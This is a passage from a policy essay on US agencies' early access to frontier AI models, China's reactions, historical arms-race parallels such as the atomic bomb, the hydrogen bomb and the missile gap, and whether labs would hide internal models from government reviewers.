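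The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi urged both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions no agreement about military decisions. Neither it nor AsiaOne's report mentions a November session of the dialogue.

The talks have not slowed the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulation. Xi and Trump have a way to warn each other about an accident, though officials still have to settle how it works. They have not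 limited what either country may build.

### What China is reacting to

Chinese officials could be reacting to what Mythos can do, to the NSA's use of it, or to the NSA's ability to see models before release. Only the last would be a direct argument against early visibility. The dates help a little to distinguish these explanations.

| Possible cause | When it became public | Reaction it might explain |
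|---|---|---|
| What Mythos can do | Early April, when Anthropic announced it | Officials' alarm; AI on the May agenda |
| The NSA's use of Mythos | April 19; the engineers' work there in June | Officials' fear of a weapon; analysts' view of the labs |
| The NSA's early sight of models | June 2, in the executive order | Interest in similar controls at home |

AI was on the agenda in May, and reports of travel limits appeared a week before Trump signed the order, so neither can be a response to the role the order gave the NSA. They could still be responses to earlier signs of government involvement, such as CAISI's testing agreements.

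The effects on Beijing of the capability and of its use by the NSA are much harder to separate. Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos within about two weeks of the model's announcement, so there was almost no period in which Beijing knew about the model but not the NSA's use of it. The two fears probably also reinforce each other, because a model that finds flaws in Chinese software is more frightening when a foreign spy agency has it, and makes that agency more frightening.

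Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment who follows Chinese debates about AI, puts more weight on AI's capabilities. He said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese discussion of AI safety had changed largely in response to the technology, and partly because groups within China had drawn leaders' attention to the subject. His account explains the interest in safety better than it explains the fear of an American weapon.

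US officials saw GPT-5.6 before launch and considered it similar to Mythos, so if early visibility were China's main concern, that review should have caused similar alarm. The reported Chinese complaints extend to other American models but single out Mythos and Anthropic. This is only weak evidence that early visibility isn't the main concern, because other differences between the companies could explain the focus on Anthropic. Anthropic reportedly has engineers at the NSA, and its chief executive has called China's ruling party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments.

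The June meetings with Chinese labs are the most likely example of China reacting to American oversight. But Trivium's analysts thought Beijing wanted to copy Washington's control over access and release, which includes the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as well as early testing. Copying such controls would be more likely to delay Chinese releases than to speed up Chinese training.

These accounts give little evidence that early visibility by itself has alarmed China, and none shows Chinese labs working faster because of it. They give more support to the worry about NSA use, which early visibility can make easier. But ending early reviews would not remove that worry, because the NSA could have bought access to Mythos after Anthropic announced it, as other agencies tried to do.

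### Secret or open oversight

The June order on the American review of models is public, but the framework, benchmarks and results are secret. Chinese officials therefore know that the NSA examines American models but can only guess what else it does with them, which feeds the security dilemma. A review that stayed entirely secret could not provoke anyone. The Cairo Review essay argues that keeping model evaluation classified "does not seem wise", especially as AI gets closer to improving itself.

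The US government could reduce some of that guesswork by publishing its rules, including which abilities it tests for, who may handle a model during review, and whether testers may use it against foreign networks. Publishing the test results would be riskier. Detailed scores could help attackers, and they might show Chinese officials that China is further behind than they thought, which in several race models leads a rival to take more risk.

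Open rules would reassure Beijing only if Chinese officials believed them, and those officials cannot inspect the NSA. They can also read NSPM-11, a public directive for US security agencies to adopt the best models as fast as possible. Secret oversight is therefore probably worse than open oversight for relations with China, but by less than the Cairo Review essay implies, because the most alarming American activity is the NSA's use of the models rather than its testing of them.

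Openness would matter most in the talks with China, because American officials can't exchange testing practices that are classified. CAISI could explain its own methods without revealing how the NSA breaks into networks.

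## What governments did in earlier races when they learned early

The events of 2026 are too recent to show how early knowledge of frontier AI affects a race. Historians know much more about the weapons races of the last century because governments have since opened many of their files. But in most of those older cases, officials learned something about a foreign rival, or thought they had, whereas a lab that briefs the NSA tells the US government what its own side can do.

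| When | Who learned what | How sure they were | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Roosevelt: a bomb might be possible, and Germany might build one | Guesswork on both points | Rose slowly, then fast from late 1941 |
| 1942 | German leaders: their own bomb would take years | Fairly sure | Fell |
| 1942–43 | Soviet officials: the West was working on a bomb | An inference, then spies' reports | Rose |
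| 1943–45 | British and US officials: Germany had no bomb | Increasingly sure | Did not fall |
| September 1949 | Truman: the Soviet Union had tested a bomb | Almost certain | Rose |
| September 1961 | US officials: the Soviet Union had few long-range missiles | Sure of the present, not the future | US build-up continued |
| 1981–82 | US and British officials: Japan planned a new kind of computer | Sure of the plan, not of its success | Rose |

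### The atomic bomb

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write. They warned him that uranium might yield extremely powerful bombs and hinted that Germany was already interested. The US government did little at first. Roosevelt approved a serious program only in October 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was practical. The program moved from research to production in mid-1942.

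According to Wellerstein's *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015), American scientists' fear of a German bomb peaked at about the same time. In June 1942, Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that "if the Germans know what we know", they should be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943. Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany and was reasoning from what his own side had discovered. His conclusion also supported his case for a faster American program.

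Compton's memo shows how people can infer a rival's progress from their own. An NSA official who watched the self-directed research model at work might likewise conclude, without any evidence from China, that a Chinese lab must be close to building one.

Compton was right that the Germans understood the physics. But in June 1942 their leaders decided not to prioritize a bomb. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists who advised him expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany was short of materials and workers. They also thought the Americans were very unlikely to succeed. So German officials learned early about their own side's project and let it stay small. Safety was at most a minor reason, although the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not guarantee that a chain reaction wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

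By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany's atomic bomb program was making no real progress. It had a spy at a German scientific publisher, Heisenberg's movements were easy to follow, and nobody could find the factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but wrote that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

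In November 1944, Samuel Goudsmit, scientific leader of a US mission that searched captured laboratories, found papers in Strasbourg. He later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons (quoted in the US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). Groves apparently had doubts until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the remaining materials and scientists.

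The Manhattan Project went on at full speed after it was clear that Germany was not a competitor. Wellerstein names Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, as the only scientist who then left Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled that some colleagues wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let other people decide how their work would be used.

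By 1944, the project also had purposes that did not depend on Germany. In June 1943, Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science adviser, had talked with the president about using the bomb against Japan. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This account rests on Rotblat's memory alone, and he wrote it down about 40 years later, but it would explain why good news about Germany made so little difference to Groves.

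### The journals that went quiet

In the spring of 1939, a group of physicists tried to persuade colleagues in several countries to stop publishing research on chain reactions. Such restrictions took hold more than a year later, according to *Scientists with a secret* (Physics Today, 1976), and until then anyone could read the results. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (February 1941) urged the Soviet government to organize work on atomic weapons, citing recent papers that had mostly appeared abroad. The Soviet program nevertheless stalled after Germany invaded that June.

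Missing articles in American journals then gave away secret nuclear work. TIME reported that US scientific publications had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that *The Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. In 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one too. The army released him in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western work, according to Scientific Russia's profile of Flyorov.

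The story shows that secrecy can alert a rival, especially when it begins suddenly in a field that used to publish freely. But the letter's importance is easy to exaggerate. Flyorov had already been arguing for a Soviet program, and it is uncertain whether Stalin read the letter, although the physicist Igor Kurchatov and a senior science official confirmed that they had heard from Flyorov. Soviet spies supplied much better evidence, and the historian William Burr (2009) writes that they saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building its own bomb.

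### The hydrogen bomb

On September 3, 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. All 111 earlier alerts from the US detection system had natural causes, such as earthquakes. This time several laboratories agreed that the dust came from an atomic bomb, and on September 23 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set one off.

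Three days earlier, CIA analysts had still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Burr notes that the Soviet government had kept its test secret so as not to give the United States a reason to speed up, and did not know that the Americans could detect it. Its fear was justified, because the discovery contributed to NSC 68, a 1950 government report that called for huge military spending, and set off a debate about the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which physicists expected to be up to a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

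The debate over the hydrogen bomb is the closest historical parallel to a briefing about an internal model, because Truman was learning about a weapon his own scientists thought they could build. Physicists had been studying it for seven years, but Truman apparently first heard of it in early October 1949, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*. He received plenty of advice to hold back. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers unanimously opposed an all-out effort, though they thought it would more likely than not produce a bomb within five years.

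The commission itself split three to two in Lilienthal (1949), *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, with the majority recommending against developing the weapon at that time. The other two wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international controls first, then go ahead if that failed and the military agreed. All five commissioners told Truman that if both countries went ahead, they would "intensify in a new way the arms race", and that perhaps ten such bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere.

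The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), by contrast, wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, also pressed for a crash program. On January 31, 1950, Truman directed the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on the bomb.

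Truman knew the dangers and still chose to go faster. But he had learned about the hydrogen bomb just after learning that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, and no one can know what he would have done if his advisers had told him in 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs. This order of events gives some support to people who want officials to hear about a capability before a crisis.

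In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York examined what would have happened if the United States had held back. He found that both countries had started high-priority programs at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950, so Truman's decision probably did not start the Soviet one. The United States set off its first full hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb three years later. If only the United States had held back, York thought the Soviets would probably have needed until 1957 or 1958. Without the 1952 test, they would not have known that a much better design existed or had any clues its fallout may have offered. Even in his worst plausible case, the two countries would have tested their first such bombs within months of each other, and America's large stock of ordinary atomic bombs would have kept it safe.

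York admitted that the best result, in which both countries avoided or long delayed the weapon, had much less than an even chance. He also had the advantage of hindsight. But his account suggests that the Joint Chiefs overestimated the danger of waiting.

### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American officials feared a "missile gap", meaning a Soviet lead big enough to destroy most US bombers on the ground, but they had very little evidence of one. A 1975 CIA study described "an information gap of major proportions" as central to the dispute.

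The military services and the CIA filled this gap with different estimates. In 1960, the Air Force predicted that the Soviets would have 200 missiles ready to launch by mid-1961, while the CIA predicted 150 and the Army and Navy predicted 50, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). These figures changed slowly despite contrary evidence. In April 1960, a group of intelligence officers reported that they could find only one operational Soviet site.

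US spy satellites started photographing Soviet territory in August 1960. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, later published by the State Department, shows that by September 21, 1961, intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their first missiles, which were bulky and hard to deploy, while they developed a better one. Like the Germans in 1942, they seem to have held back because of what they knew about their own technology.

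The American build-up continued anyway. The United States had a few dozen ICBMs in 1961, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles alone.

Uncertainty about the present explains some of this. In September 1961, the agencies thought they had good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where Soviet missiles were most likely to be. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and estimated that the Soviets had about 50 launchers. He argued, among other things, that Moscow's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial force, but in doing so he assumed much of what the photographs were supposed to test.

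Uncertainty about the future probably mattered more. Satellite photographs allowed analysts to count existing launchers, but not to see how many more the Soviets planned to build. The same estimate predicted 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, and that forecast was good. By October 1963, analysts counted 105 to 120, according to US State Department records. But American planners did not want to depend on such forecasts. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, McNamara (1967) said that when he became defense secretary in 1961, he had no evidence that the Soviets planned a very large force. But they had the industry to build one, he said, and he had to prepare for the worst plausible case. He said the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

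His explanation may be a little too kind to the planners. US analysts found no sign in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*, of March 1963, that the Soviets were trying even to match American numbers, yet the build-up went on. Once a country has chosen a missile and hired the companies to make it, much more than fear keeps the build-up going, so reassuring news is less likely to stop it. The satellites may still have kept the American total down. In 1960, the Air Force had expected 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, and a government that believed this would probably have built even more.

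American officials also had to decide whether to tell Moscow what they knew. In October 1961, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric made clear in a speech that the United States was far ahead. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had influenced the speech, later thought it had humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Nobody can prove this, but a government can make a rival less secure by revealing that it knows how weak the rival is.

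### How satellites made limits checkable

Satellites eventually helped to slow the race in another way. In 1972, the two countries signed an agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers each had. Each government used its own satellites and other instruments to check that the other was complying, so neither had to let inspectors into its bases or take the other's word. Both promised not to interfere with this monitoring.

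More than a decade passed between the first satellite photographs and this agreement, so being able to see the other side's weapons made limits possible but did not make either government want them. In 1949, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, two of the scientists advising the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that countries pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They argued that existing instruments could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, but Truman chose to build the bomb.

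The 1972 agreement also limited only what satellites could see. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside each missile, and both countries kept adding warheads. Governments today would have a similar problem with AI, because a satellite can photograph a data center but can't show which model is running there or how the lab is using it.

A government that can't check what a rival is doing may not believe the rival even when it tells the truth. President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States was giving up its biological weapons, and it did. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, but the treaty had no inspections, and Soviet leaders assumed the Americans would cheat. Partly for that reason, they built the largest biological weapons program in history.

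### Japan's computers

A government can also speed up in response to a rival that hides almost nothing. In 1982, Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason. Japan had already invited Britain to take part when it presented its plans at a public conference in October 1981. British officials went to Japan to discuss working together, but advisers thought the two countries could cooperate only in very specific areas.

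Britain and the United States set up their own programs instead. The US Department of Defense began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 to develop machine intelligence, and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. American officials saw the Japanese project as a challenge to their technological lead, much as they had seen Sputnik, even though Japan was an ally and the project was civilian.

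They understood what Japan was attempting but overestimated what it would achieve. The Fifth Generation project contributed to programming research but failed commercially. Japan's openness about its plan did little to calm foreign governments, because they could not tell whether the plan would work. Some of the American money might have come without Japan's project, since people seeking a research budget can use a foreign program as a convenient argument, as Compton did in 1942.

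### What the cases support

In these cases, alarming news about a rival usually came before an acceleration, and reassuring news did little to stop a program already under way. Houghton, in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, contrasts its success against Germany with its failure to foresee the Soviet bomb. The accurate finding about Germany did not slow the American program, but the hydrogen bomb stayed a low priority while officials wrongly believed a Soviet bomb was years away.

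This suggests that good news about a rival has more effect before a government commits to a large program. German leaders thought nobody else was likely to build a bomb soon, and kept their program small. American officials thought much the same about the Soviet Union before 1949. Neither government had committed to a large program at the time. By 1944 and 1961, US officials had already built factories and set targets, and good news about their rivals no longer had much effect. If this holds for AI, evidence that China is not close to superintelligence would be more useful before Washington starts a national project than afterwards.

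These few cases can't establish a rule, and people tend to retell them as warnings. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Belfield and Ruhl use the history of nuclear competition to argue that fears about arms races can be overblown. They borrow the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that poorly fits a state's actual security situation. But a mistaken fear can still be reasonable. In 1942, nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb, and being second to Hitler might have been disastrous.

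Some scholars also doubt that knowledge of a rival drives arms programs as much as these stories imply. *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) cites two of them. Albert Wohlstetter's research from the 1970s challenged the idea that the United States had driven the race with the Soviet Union, and Colin Gray argued that each country's own circumstances fuel such competition. If they are right, better information would have done less to slow or speed up these races. The Minuteman build-up fits their view fairly well.

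The results were more mixed when governments learned early about their own side's work. German officials held back on an atomic bomb and Soviet officials on their first missiles, after learning mainly that the weapons were slow or impractical to build. The managers in the example would be telling the NSA nearly the opposite, that their model works. Truman heard something similar about the hydrogen bomb, which gave him the option of building it. He also heard serious warnings about the danger, and he went ahead.

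### Where AI built by companies differs

The scientists who warned Roosevelt in 1939 asked for modest help, such as securing uranium supplies and finding money for experiments. But building a bomb required factories that only a government could pay for, so if the scientists had kept quiet, the American bomb might have come years later. Frontier labs already have the money, chips and staff to train new models, so the race continues even if a lab keeps quiet. A warning to the NSA is therefore less likely than the 1939 letter was to start a program from nothing, though it could still bring the state into a race already under way between companies.

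The Manhattan Project also had no customers. Groves could stop physicists from publishing and keep the whole project secret, while AI companies sell models to the public and to foreign businesses. Chinese labs can learn a good deal by using those models, regardless of what the NSA knows. A model used only inside a company is more like a wartime bomb project, since rivals have to infer its existence from leaks, spies or a sudden halt in publishing.

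Officials also had much more authority over the earlier projects. Roosevelt could have ordered an end to the Manhattan Project, and Truman could have decided not to build the hydrogen bomb, because the government owned the laboratories and paid for the work. An NSA director who decided that the self-directed research model was too dangerous to use would have to persuade the lab to stop, or find an official with the legal power to stop it.

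## Whether the prospect of state involvement makes labs more secretive

Officials can act on an internal model only if they know about it. Labs would keep secrets even without government involvement, because competitors copy good ideas and spies steal model weights. But a lab that expects disclosure to bring delay, government control or a takeover has another reason to keep quiet. If that reason is strong enough, a government that reacts harshly to what it finds out will learn less as a result.

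### From whom a lab would hide

A lab that fears state control has a reason to hide a model from its own government. It has other reasons to hide the model from everyone else, and telling an agency may leave everyone else better or worse informed.

| Audience | What the lab may fear | What may change if the lab tells the NSA |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies | Delay, control or takeover | They learn more |
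| The public and outside researchers | Criticism and pressure for regulation | They may learn less, if officials ask for confidentiality |
| Competitors | Imitation, or a faster race | Little, unless the news leaks |
| Foreign rivals | Theft of weights and methods | Spies may face better defenses, but have one more place to look |
| Allied governments | Further delays | They may have to wait until US officials finish |

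Officials knew about the labs' cryptographic findings months before the public did. Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". The agencies' early knowledge therefore came with an agreement, at least in effect, to delay telling others.

Allies may also have to wait for access. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British government testers saw them. The aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners got the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). If the labs agreed, American officials gained time, but British testers, who might have noticed something the Americans missed, got the models later.

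Labs may also trust some US agencies more than others. CAISI's agreements with labs, which NIST (2026) described in May, allow for testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. Labs often provide models with reduced or no safeguards for these tests. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). A lab might trust civilian testers with such a model but hesitate if it expects the model, or news about it, to reach others.

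Some people want labs to be more open with their own government and more secretive towards everyone else. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes that the government treat the riskiest models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Staff would need security clearances, and the government would audit data centers. Arnold, a political scientist, has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, but he thinks Chinese espionage justifies secrecy in this case. For less risky models, he would require transparency and safety evaluations, and keep only sensitive assets secret, such as weights and new algorithms. His plan would make theft harder, but outside researchers would probably no longer be able to examine the models that most need their criticism.

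### When hiding pays

A lab that tells an agency about a model gets help as well as scrutiny. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models to American and British government researchers, who found previously unknown vulnerabilities and ways to attack the models. The lab may also gain goodwill, and if the model later causes harm, the lab's managers can say they warned the government.

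The main drawback is that officials may block the model. Blocking it could disrupt research as well as sales if officials used nationality rules like those of June 2026. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* cites estimates that 30% to 70% of Anthropic's employees are foreign. Investors may also value a lab less if it can't decide when to sell its best products. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called government-controlled delays "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

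A lab that hides a model avoids these drawbacks unless someone finds out. An employee might talk, the model might cause an accident, or another company might tip off officials, as Amazon reportedly did about Fable 5. Officials would then have reason to distrust the lab and seek closer control over it.

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations interact. Suppose that

- a blocked model costs the lab 100 points;
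- telling officials brings 20 points' worth of help and goodwill;
- officials who discover a hidden model block it and impose a penalty worth another 100 points; and
- a lab whose hidden model stays hidden gains and loses nothing.

| Chance that officials block a reported model | Chance that they discover a hidden one | Average result of telling | Average result of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | +10 | −40 |
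| 80% | 20% | −60 | −40 |
| 80% | 40% | −60 | −80 |

When officials rarely block the models that labs report, a lab does better to report. When officials usually block them, the lab does better to hide its model, because it would rather take a small chance of a large loss than accept a likely one. If the chance of discovery doubles and officials stay just as harsh, reporting becomes the better choice again. The switch from hiding to reporting comes at a 30% chance of discovery. Above 40%, reporting is better even if officials block every model that labs report.

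A larger penalty for hiding a model can also make telling the better choice when officials are harsh. In the middle row, this happens once the penalty exceeds 200 points. But a formal penalty requires a duty to report, and the June order is voluntary, so a lab that says nothing breaks no rule. If there were no penalty and officials blocked 80% of reported models, telling would be better only if the chance of discovery exceeded 60%.

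What "harsher" means also matters. A more severe power need not make labs secretive if officials seldom use it against labs that come forward. Suppose officials took over labs instead of blocking models, so that a lab lost 200 points instead of 100, while all the chances stayed the same. A lab would have more reason to hide a model only if officials were more likely to act against a reported model than to discover a hidden one. In the top row the reverse is true, so the threat of a takeover strengthens the case for telling.

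Real labs have more than two choices. They can report a model after using it for months, or describe it in terms that alarm nobody. They can also avoid learning what it can do. If the law punishes a lab only for concealing test results, managers who fear those results can decide not to run the test, so a duty to report works better with a duty to test.

The chance that officials will discover a model probably depends most on whether it is a product or an internal model. They will see a product within weeks whatever the lab does, so the lab loses little by showing it to them early. The self-directed research model has no launch date, so its managers could reasonably expect to keep it secret for much longer.

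### What labs have told agencies

In 2026, the best-known labs told agencies a good deal that no law required them to disclose. They reported their cryptographic findings, and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for the government before and after the June controls on Anthropic's models. In early August, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that previewing capabilities was the main topic of Sam Altman's White House meetings.

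The cryptographic findings are the best evidence that labs will disclose what they could have hidden, because the findings came from unreleased models. But the labs had unusual reasons to disclose them. The weaknesses threatened their own systems and everyone else's, and the government could do far more than a company to persuade banks and utilities to replace their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI also made their discoveries separately, so each had reason to think others would make them too. A lab with a model that speeds up AI research has less reason to disclose it, since the lab can keep the advantage and nobody outside needs to fix anything.

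Outsiders also can't check whether a lab took one day or two months to report the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported them "promptly", but they have chosen not to publish exactly when they found them.

The June controls were a natural test of whether harsh treatment makes labs withdraw. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic already had a partnership with CAISI for testing models before release. This cooperation didn't protect it, and other labs might have concluded that cooperating gains them little. Yet Anthropic then promised the government more access, and OpenAI agreed to limit its launch. If OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic's treatment, as the Center for American Progress infers, fear made a lab more compliant, at least with a model it was about to release anyway. Nobody outside the labs knows whether fear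 also made them more careful about what they say about models with no release date.

More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta, including senior executives, have signed a call for Washington to help build tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, July 2026). Altman has also said that the government, rather than any one company, should decide the pace of development, according to Axios. People who hold these views may be less willing to help managers hide a dangerous model, which would make it more likely to be discovered.

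Others in the industry are worried about what the government might do. In March, after the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, Futurism described new fears of nationalization among industry leaders. In June, investors and executives told Axios that they wanted rules instead of ad hoc decisions about access. But none of the executives, employees or investors quoted in these reports says that fear of state control changed what a lab disclosed.

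That silence is weak evidence, because a company that had hidden a model from the NSA would be unlikely to say so. The labs whose conduct is public also talk to the government most. So there is reasonable evidence that large labs still show officials their upcoming products, some evidence that they report certain discoveries from unreleased models, and almost none about what they leave out.

### Inventions that the US government kept secret

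Economists have better evidence about what companies do after they show the state something and the state restricts it. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies secrecy orders on American patents in the Second World War. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for a public description of the invention, so a company that applied for one was voluntarily telling the government what it had made.

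From July 1940, the US Patent Office could withhold a patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. Staff from four wartime agencies reviewed sensitive applications, and one agency's recommendation was enough for an order. Lifting an order early required all four to agree, and an official at the time described a "natural tendency" to leave orders in place out of caution. Applicants could not appeal. They could offer the invention to the government and ask for payment later, but if they disclosed it without permission, they risked up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

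The government issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, covering roughly one in 25 patent applications. In the broad field of computers and communications, which included radar, it ordered secrecy for more than a quarter of the applications filed at the height of the war. It lifted nearly all of the orders on November 30, 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear inventions.

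Gross identified 8,475 of the affected applications in government archives. To see how the orders changed companies' behavior, he compared each company's patenting before the war with its patenting afterwards, in five-year periods up to 1960. He included only companies that had patents before 1940 and received at least one order. He therefore compared companies that had many of their wartime applications sealed with companies that had few sealed, so the results are less likely to reflect only a difference between weapons makers and other companies.

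Companies with a larger share of sealed applications in a field were more likely to stop patenting in that field after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting altogether for a time. The effect was strongest among small companies (those with fewer than 20 patents before the war) and companies that had no contract with the government's wartime research office.

These companies may have stopped inventing in the affected fields, or they may have kept inventing but hidden their work from the government. Patent records can't show which happened. Gross thinks the companies mostly changed their research, because large companies would have reacted more strongly if the orders had mainly led companies to rely on trade secrets. But at a meeting in August 1945, representatives of several agencies feared that a peacetime version of the policy would lead inventors to hide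 their work.

The orders also held back people who might have built on the inventions. Applications from 1940 usually stayed secret for years, but those from 1945 for only a few months. Among companies without wartime research contracts, Gross found that secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to attract a later citation than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for differences between fields and years. Most of the loss was among inventions that would have followed within three or four years, so the secrecy delayed progress more than it permanently prevented it.

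The policy did keep inventions secret. New technical words from the sealed patents became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945. Almost none of the new chemical terms from sealed patents appeared in the chemical company Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 product catalogs, compared with about a tenth of those from ordinary patents.

If AI labs behave like these companies, small labs that don't sell to the government are the most likely to share less with officials, who already know the least about them. Large labs with government contracts might keep cooperating, which would make the system seem to work better than it does.

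The comparison has limits, though. Patent applicants came forward because they wanted a monopoly that only the government could grant. Labs have less reason to do so, since they can build and use a model without the NSA's help. A chemical company could also move its research to a less sensitive field, but a frontier lab can hardly stop working on general-purpose AI.

In 1951, Congress made the policy milder by limiting each secrecy order to one year unless an agency renews it, and by letting applicants appeal. Between 2005 and 2015, the Patent Office issued 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000. The state can still impose secrecy, but an inventor who applies for a patent today runs a far smaller risk of it than one who applied in 1943.

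### Secrecy that agencies add

Even if a lab tells an agency everything, outsiders may know less than before if the agency keeps the results to itself. In June 2026, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In a letter included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and one other official to let publication resume. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and cited CAISI's work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had helped American businesses avoid them.

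CAISI has kept publishing. Since June, NIST has listed assessments of two models from the Chinese lab Z.ai, draft guidance on testing, and a joint exercise with the UK's AI Security Institute. But Washington loses nothing by embarrassing a Chinese lab. Publishing an alarming finding about an unreleased American model would be a harder test of openness, and the public would not know if officials had decided against it.

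The June order lets officials share assessments from the classified tests with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision largely to the officials (Federal Register). Hickok (2026) objects in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office. Outside researchers can't learn where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. Even some of a model's own developers may not learn how it scored if they lack a security clearance.

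Hickok accepts that there is a reason to classify the benchmarks, because they could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. That is a much weaker reason to hide how the review works than to hide the test questions. In September, 28 organizations, from the progressive group Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute, asked President Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepted that he might need to withhold parts of it, but said that members of Congress need full access while they write their own rules. It also warned that a framework known only to the largest labs could entrench them.

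Classified reviews can therefore hide risks from people who might have acted on them. Outsiders can test a released model themselves, so they lose the most from this secrecy when a model stays inside the lab. Members of Congress can read about the GPT-5.6 delay in the news, but they need the test results to judge whether officials were too cautious or not cautious enough. If VandeHei is right that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, secrecy also hides evidence of how dangerous those models were, which voters and lawmakers would want. He found it unclear why officials keep this quiet.

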